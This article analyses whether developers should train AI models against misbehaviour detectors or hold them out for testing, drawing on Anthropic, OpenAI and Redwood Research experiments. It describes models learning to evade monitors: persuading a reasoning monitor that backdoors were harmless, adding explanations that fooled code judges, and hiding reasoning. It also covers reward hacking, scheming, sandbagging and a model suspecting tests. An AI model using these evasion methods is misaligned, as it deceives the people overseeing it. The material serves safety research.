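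Anthropic researchers tested whether a model can hide reasoning that it needs. They gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 programming problems and rewarded it for solving them while inserting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the program misbehave on a particular input. They also rewarded it for evading a monitor. To make evasion easier, they first fine-tuned it on reasoning that they had reworded to look innocent, and told it how the evaluation worked.

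One monitor read only the code and another read the reasoning as well. A combined monitor flagged a solution if either of them did. The researchers set each of the three to flag 1% of honest solutions. They then trained a separate version of the model against each one and tested whether longer reasoning helped it to produce working backdoors that went unnoticed:

| Monitor used in training | Effect of longer reasoning |
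|---|---|
| Code only | More undetected backdoors with nearly every doubling |
| Reasoning and code | An early gain, then little more |
| Either of the two | No benefit |

The version trained against the reasoning monitor seems to have learned to persuade it that obvious backdoors were harmless. The code-only monitor still caught them, although the reasoning monitor also had access to the code. Extra information can therefore make a monitor easier to mislead if the monitored model wrote it. For the same reason, Anthropic removes an agent's explanations before Claude Code's classifier checks the agent's commands.

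The third row is the encouraging one, because even deliberate training didn't teach the model to reason usefully without being detected. But the experiment used one model from early 2025 and several orders of magnitude less compute than a commercial training run. Anthropic says the experiment provides no significant evidence against the usual practice of keeping reasoning monitors out of training.

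Other evidence suggests that models have difficulty disguising their reasoning. OpenAI asked several leading models to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and they did surprisingly badly. Larger models did somewhat better, while more post-training and longer reasoning made control worse. However, these tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the reward changed the model's reasoning during training without any such instruction.

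The results are compatible if the effect of training against a monitor depends on how much the misbehaviour relies on reasoning. A model can stop describing a simple shortcut and still take it, but it may have much more difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without writing any of it down. A reasoning monitor would then be more likely to stay reliable for harm that takes a lot of planning than for the simple hacks that are common in training.

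### Pressure that nobody intended

A developer can also weaken a detector by accidentally training against it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that a technical error let Anthropic's reward system see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that outsiders therefore have less reason to trust what the models' reasoning reveals.

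It is unclear how much harm the error did. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. Redwood points out that Anthropic's own risk report didn't rely much on reasoning monitors.

A small manual check could have found the problem. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing it. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

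OpenAI has had similar accidents and reported no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that this rules out a huge, easily measured effect. But an effect too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have seriously damaged the monitor.

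### Signs to watch during training

A falling flag rate is what a developer hopes to see, but evasion produces it too. In this invented example, two runs start from the same place and end with the same flag rate:

| | Start | Run A, end | Run B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are bad | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Flag rate | 20% | 8% | 8% |
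| Unflagged outputs that are bad | 5% | 0.9% | 17% |

Run A has fixed most of the behaviour, while run B has fixed none of it. The developer can tell them apart by checking 50 unflagged outputs from each run with a method that doesn't affect the reward, such as careful manual review. On average, this check will find fewer than one bad output from run A and about nine from run B. If the flag rate falls while this independent measure stays the same, the detector is failing.

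Standard tests can supply another independent measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. Their score, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor doesn't flag. In the example, it would stay at 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 in run A and fall to 0.19 in run B. Unlike recall alone, it doesn't reward a monitor for flagging everything. A developer who runs the tests only at the end won't know whether training caused a low score or the score was low from the start, so it makes sense to test several saved versions of the model.

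Detector scores can reveal evasion even when nothing is flagged. In the model that lied in 93% of its answers, almost all the lies scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers to the same questions. Cundy and Gleave could have caught those with a lower threshold, though with more false positives. A developer should therefore compare the whole range of scores with those of known honest outputs, and manually check any cluster just below the threshold. Elevated scores are a reason to investigate but don't prove lying, since the DPO-trained model also had them although 85% of its answers were true.

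If the detector is a probe that reads the trained model's activations, the developer can also track how far the activations on stored examples of bad outputs drift during training. All training changes activations somewhat, so a run without the penalty gives a baseline for judging how much of the drift the penalty caused.

This sign can come too late. In Wong and colleagues' runs with probe penalties, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and the drift appeared only after hacking had become dominant. A steady probe score on stored text therefore doesn't rule out that the model is evading the probe with new kinds of text.

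Growing disagreement between detectors is useful when they fail in different ways. In Anthropic's experiment, the version that had learned to pass the reasoning monitor still triggered the code-only monitor, so a developer running both would have seen them disagree more and more often.

Detectors with similar weaknesses may fail together. Wong and colleagues trained models against one LLM judge, then tested three other judges not used in training. The first judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the others' fell by 30% to 34%. Stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy. But in those runs, agreement among all four judges that an answer was acceptable would have been much weaker evidence at the end of training than at the start.

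## Which detectors to train on and which to keep for testing

A developer with several detectors can train on some of them and hold out the others, then discard any finished model that fails the held-out detectors. This can have very different results from training on those detectors, even though both methods select for models that pass.

### Discarding whole models

Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. Only one idea in ten works. The company also has a test that flags 90% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. A small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass the test without making it aligned.

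If the company penalises the model for failing the test, training will probably produce that small change. Every model then passes, but still only 10% of them are aligned.

If the company instead leaves the test out of training and applies it to finished models, 100 runs turn out like this on average:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
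| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. Since 18% pass, the company needs about 5.6 runs for each one.

Penalizing flagged outputs during training turns misaligned models that would have failed the test into misaligned models that pass it. Discarding a model that fails doesn't change the next one, so the test's error rates still hold. Discarding also gives training much less feedback from the detector. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the model could learn from about 100,000 verdicts on its rollouts, while a company that rejects four models and accepts the fifth has used five.

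Discarding can't make up for a weak test. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A second good test would help more. If its error rates matched the 90% test's and its mistakes were independent, it would raise the aligned share of passing models from 50% to 90%, and each pass would take about 11 runs. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first test, the share would stay at 50%.

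Discarding bad runs and retraining with new seeds also works only if some runs stay clean. In the coding task, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, so new seeds would probably not have helped. On the easier problems, four of the ten runs stayed clean, so a developer who could recognise a clean run would have needed about 2.5 attempts on average to get one.

### When failed runs are too expensive

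Few companies can afford to discard four or five of their largest training runs. If 18% of models pass and the company can pay for three runs, there is a 55% chance that none passes. If none does, the company must release a model that failed, release nothing, or find a reason to distrust the test.

Distrusting the test would be a mistake here, because only one of the 82 failures is an aligned model. If nine ideas in ten worked, half of the failures would be false positives, and distrusting the test would be much more reasonable. But a company that has just seen three models fail has evidence that its ideas are worse than it hoped.

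The company can also move the threshold, with the same trade-off as for single outputs. The error rates below are invented, and one idea in ten still works:

| Threshold | Aligned models flagged | Misaligned models flagged | Runs per pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 60% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Standard | 10% | 90% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Strict | 50% | 99% | 17 | 85% |

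A tight budget pushes the company towards the lenient threshold, where more than three quarters of the models it accepts are misaligned.

All these figures assume that each idea succeeds or fails independently. That is unlikely when the same people think of all the ideas and train similar models on similar data. Say there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none of them does. On average, 10% still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if four models fail and the fifth passes, its chance of being aligned is only about 10%, because four failures suggest that none of the ideas works.

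When a model fails a test, it makes more sense to find out why than to pick another idea at random. The company can do much of this work on small, inexpensive models. But if it keeps adjusting its method until a model passes, it gradually fits the method to the test, even though the test never affects the reward. It therefore needs one set of tests for developing the method and another for deciding whether to release the model.

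### When training on the test could still pay off

Training on a test can be worthwhile even if it makes the test less reliable. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

In the first example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models are nine times as likely to pass, so the odds are even for a model that passes. Training on the test usually makes it easier for misaligned models to pass, but it may also produce more aligned models.

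Suppose training on the detector raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, and the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%. If aligned models still pass 90% of the time, two thirds of the models that pass are aligned, and the company needs an average of 1.9 runs to get a model that passes. Both figures are better than with discarding alone. But if training raises the aligned share only to 15% and every model passes, only 15% of the models that pass are aligned.

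Nobody has measured these quantities for the kind of misalignment people worry about most. The favourable case is most plausible early in training, when the model may be too weak to fake a good result and its habits are still easy to change. Late in training, when the model is more capable, it may be easier to teach it to pass the detector than to change its aims.

### The case for never training on reasoning or internals

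According to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), many people in AI safety regard the use of interpretability in training as "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, have warned against it. They expect training against a detector of bad thoughts to produce some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect.

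A comment on Nanda's post explains why this matters more for reasoning and activations than for behaviour. A model's activations produce its written reasoning, and its reasoning leads to its actions. If a company trains only on actions, it can still check the reasoning for a bad motive. If it trains on the reasoning too, it can still examine the activations, but once it trains on those as well, it has no earlier stage left to check.

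Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, although it hadn't written this in its reasoning. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use, so Anthropic would have put too much trust in those tests if it had looked only at the model's actions and written reasoning.

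Commercial incentives strengthen the case for a ban. Critics in the same discussion expect companies to use any useful technique until someone proves that it hides bad behaviour. This is hard to prove if the technique has disabled the best detector.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also objects to training on visible behaviour, because training on human ratings rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would prefer to understand a model's internals well enough to write the intended aim directly into them. That would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do it, and developers of chat models already depend heavily on ratings of outputs. His objection is therefore more useful as a warning about current methods than as advice for a company that has to train a model this year.

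### The case for training on some of them

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a ban on using a model's internals in training applies a stricter standard than developers apply anywhere else, because every training method rewards some measurable substitute for good behaviour, such as human ratings. He thinks researchers should test empirically whether activations are a more fragile substitute than answers.

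Some training goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals. Two models can give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other because it has noticed that it is being tested. A judge who reads only the answer can't reward just the honest model, but a judge with a good enough probe might be able to.

Nanda also thinks that a detector doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, because training tends to produce the easiest change that increases the reward. If behaving well is nearly as rewarding as cheating and easy to learn, even a fairly weak detector may be enough to make the model learn to behave well instead. But if the model can get a high reward only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very strong. This fits the coding experiments, where easier problems reduced hacking with and without a monitor.

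Nanda worries more about probes that the developer regularly retrains during a run. When the model evades a frozen probe, its activations may still contain the information, and the developer may be able to recover it with a new probe at the end. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, each new version closes off the model's latest way of evading it, and the model may end up with activations that no simple probe can read. But he also expects retraining to make the method more effective.

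The coding experiments give some evidence that a fresh probe would work. Wong and colleagues penalised the model with a probe on layer 22 and checked probes on four other layers, all trained on the same data. The scores drifted down on layer 22 and somewhat on layer 18, hardly moved on layer 9, and rose slightly on layers 27 and 35. The damage was therefore mostly local, so a probe elsewhere in the model might have kept working.

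But before any drift appeared, the model had learned hacks that the original probe missed. Other probes trained on the same data may miss many of those hacks too, even on layers that haven't drifted.

Nanda is also unsure how much a company would lose by using interpretability in training, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it for testing. This is a good reason to research such training on small models, but a weaker reason to train a leading model this way, since a detector that is unreliable today may be the basis of a good one next year.

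A compromise is to train on several detectors that work differently and keep others for testing. A model may easily find a hidden change that fools one detector, but a change that fools a code checker, a reasoning monitor and a probe together may be harder to learn than honest work. Anthropic's backdoor experiment from the previous section is the best evidence for this, because longer reasoning didn't help the model that trained against either of two monitors. The compromise fails if the detectors share a weakness, and the more detectors the company trains on, the fewer it has left to test for one.

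### Deciding by what the detector is for

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a way to work out when training on a detector increases the worst risk. It concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. The finished model may be aligned (with probability a), a weak schemer that the monitor can catch (w), or a strong schemer that evades it (s).

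Suppose training removes every weak schemer and changes the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by a factor R. The new probability of a strong schemer is then

s / (s + R × a).

Because a + w + s = 1, this is no higher than before only if

R ≥ 1 + w/a.

If 60% of models are aligned (a), 30% are weak schemers (w) and 10% are strong schemers (s), and training favours neither aligned models nor strong schemers (R = 1), the chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%. To avoid that increase, R has to be at least 1.5. If 60% of models were weak schemers and only 30% were aligned, R would have to be at least 3.

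Frequent alarms from separately trained models are therefore a reason for more caution about training on the monitor, even though they also provide more examples of what to avoid. If all the alarms come from one model, they are much weaker evidence of how often a new run would produce a schemer.

The same formula also applies to discarding, which leaves R at 1 if the runs are independent and the test doesn't reject aligned models. In the first example, there were 10 aligned models for every 9 misaligned ones that passed. Penalising failures changed this to 10 for every 90, so R was 0.1. Nobody knows R for a real training method. A developer could estimate it by training on some monitors and testing with others, but the result might not hold for kinds of scheming that none of those monitors measures.

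Even a small increase in the chance of producing a strong schemer can outweigh a large increase in the chance of producing an aligned model. This is because a company can watch a weak schemer closely or refuse to release it, but may trust a strong one with important work. Training against a detector may still make sense if other safeguards would contain a strong schemer, or if the company is about to depend on the model so heavily that a weak schemer would be disastrous too.

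There are also reasons to leave weak schemers alone when R is high. A model that schemes visibly can help convince sceptics that the problem exists. It may also help researchers estimate how common hidden scheming is.

The decision therefore depends on what the company wants to learn from the detector later. Careless work and simple reward hacks happen often, and users or hidden tests will reveal many that the detector misses. A comment on the post says training is also reasonable for sandbagging (deliberately poor work), where repeated examples teach the company little. A detector of planned deception is more valuable as a test, because the company may have no other sign of the deception it misses.

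This distinction is hard to maintain if one detector does both jobs. A company that trains its model to stop writing "I'll skip the tests" in its reasoning may only want to fix the model's coding. But the training may also teach the model to leave incriminating plans out of its reasoning, which would make the same monitor worse at finding scheming.

### How much the detectors' errors overlap

Much of the disagreement about partial training comes down to whether a held-out detector will catch what the training detector misses. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose both detectors have a recall of r, and their misses have a correlation of φ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Among the outputs that the training detector misses, the held-out detector catches

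r × (1 − φ).

If the training detector and the held-out detector each have a recall of 80% and their misses are uncorrelated, the held-out detector catches 80% of the bad outputs that the training detector misses. At a correlation of 0.5 it catches 40% of them, and at 1 it catches none. Training pushes the model towards the outputs that the training detector misses, so the share of these that the held-out detector catches is a better guide to its value than its average recall.

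Before training, a developer can estimate how often the held-out detector catches bad outputs that the training detector misses. Out of 200 known bad outputs, a training detector with 80% recall misses about 40. If the held-out detector catches 16 of those, its recall on them is 40%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. This recall may be lower after training, because the model can learn new ways to evade both detectors.

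The overlap can be large. In the coding task, the held-out judges lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The comparison covers only three training runs, so the size of the losses is uncertain, but the 95% ranges for all three judges exclude zero, running from 12% to 51% overall.

All four judges had the same prompt, which probably made their mistakes more alike. Wong and colleagues also looked for features that became more common in hacks when the model trained against a judge. An explanation followed the code in 29% of these hacks, compared with 5% of hacks without a monitor. Labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21% of hacks. Both features made the original judge slightly less accurate, despite an instruction in its prompt not to trust the model's explanations.

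Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so these two can't explain most of the loss. But they show why buying a judge from another company may not give a developer an independent test. Language models trained on similar text may accept the same explanation. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict helped one judge in the coding task and made another worse, so it wasn't a reliable solution either.

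A held-out detector is better if it uses different evidence from the detector used in training. For code, the developer can run a second set of tests that the model can't access or overwrite, and the model's explanations won't affect the result. For a claim about the world, someone can check the source. Planned deception is harder to check because there may be no outside evidence until the model acts. This is the strongest practical reason to hold out detectors that monitor the model's reasoning and activations.

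### Using a flag without training on it

A developer can respond to a flag without rewarding the model for a lower detector score. The most direct way is to fix the task. In the coding environment, the developer could run the tests in a separate process so that the model's code can't replace them. That removes the benefit of the hack whether or not the detector would have caught it. If the flag was wrong, the developer loses some time inspecting a sound task.

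When the fault is in the model, the developer can return to a saved version from before the problem began. Going back from step 300 to step 250 of a 400-step run loses 50 steps instead of the whole run. But if nothing else changes, the problem may come back, especially in a task where every run ends in hacking. The developer also needs to be sure that the older version doesn't already have an early form of the problem.

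A third option is to turn the case into a general rule. An LLM judge describes what went wrong, a person checks the description, and the developer writes a rule such as "Do not change the code that grades your work." The developer then trains the model on new examples that follow the rule. Unlike a penalty, which applies only to the hacks the detector flags, this might also prevent hacks it would have missed. The human check can catch wrong flags before they affect training.

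These methods can still favour behaviour that the detector misses. If the developer tries ten rules and keeps the one that produces the fewest flags, that rule may produce so few partly because it hides bad behaviour well. Each choice gives the model far less information about the detector than thousands of penalised rollouts would, but someone still has to check the chosen rule with a detector that wasn't used to choose it.

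The method should also fit the severity of the problem. Fixing a task is a sensible response to a coding hack. But if a detector gives good evidence that a model is scheming, a new rule and a clean result on the same detector would be very weak grounds for releasing the model.

### What companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they keep the chain of thought away from the models that grade answers for safety. Other training can still shape it. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model first learns to imitate reasoning that refers to written safety rules, which shapes the text that a monitor later checks. This is probably less risky than training on a monitor, because it doesn't penalise the model for writing out a bad plan.

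Both companies have also broken their own rule by accident. The error that exposed reasoning in 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes was the largest of three known cases at Anthropic. Redwood Research reports that a much smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6 mostly affected the end of training, when changes may have more influence on the finished model. The Claude Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training.

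Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable system to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses about another company's software, but even ten times that effort would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Training accidents can also affect later models. If a company trains a new model on reasoning written by an old one, the new model may also leave out whatever the old one learned to leave out. For each held-out detector, the company therefore needs a record of what earlier models were trained on, not just the latest run.

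Monitors themselves need testing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how staff tried to defeat the system that monitors training. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that the staff had tested only one key component of that system. A good result for one component doesn't show that the whole system works, because bad episodes may never reach that component.

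OpenAI found its own accidents by building an automatic scanner and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of episodes, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI found that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant while it trained with this grader. OpenAI also repeated the training of the related GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score.

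The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. The model may still have stopped mentioning something it had rarely mentioned before. If it had revealed a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had punished only those, the punished episodes would be 15 in a million, too few to noticeably change an average score. But the training runs are so large that these episodes could still teach the model to stop revealing that desire. The reviewer put the probability that the accident had suppressed this kind of evidence at roughly 3%.

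The same review warns against focusing only on accidental grading, since spillover from ordinary training on answers may matter more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of leading models when it was published. It also found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer. A company can therefore sometimes replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, and get similar ability with better monitoring. OpenAI calls the extra computing this needs a "monitorability tax".

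OpenAI has since added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of four older reasoning models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so outsiders can look for a decline in monitorability from one model to the next. Because the company has published most of the tests, it now has to keep them out of its training data. A developer who uses the test scores to choose training methods will need other tests for the final check.
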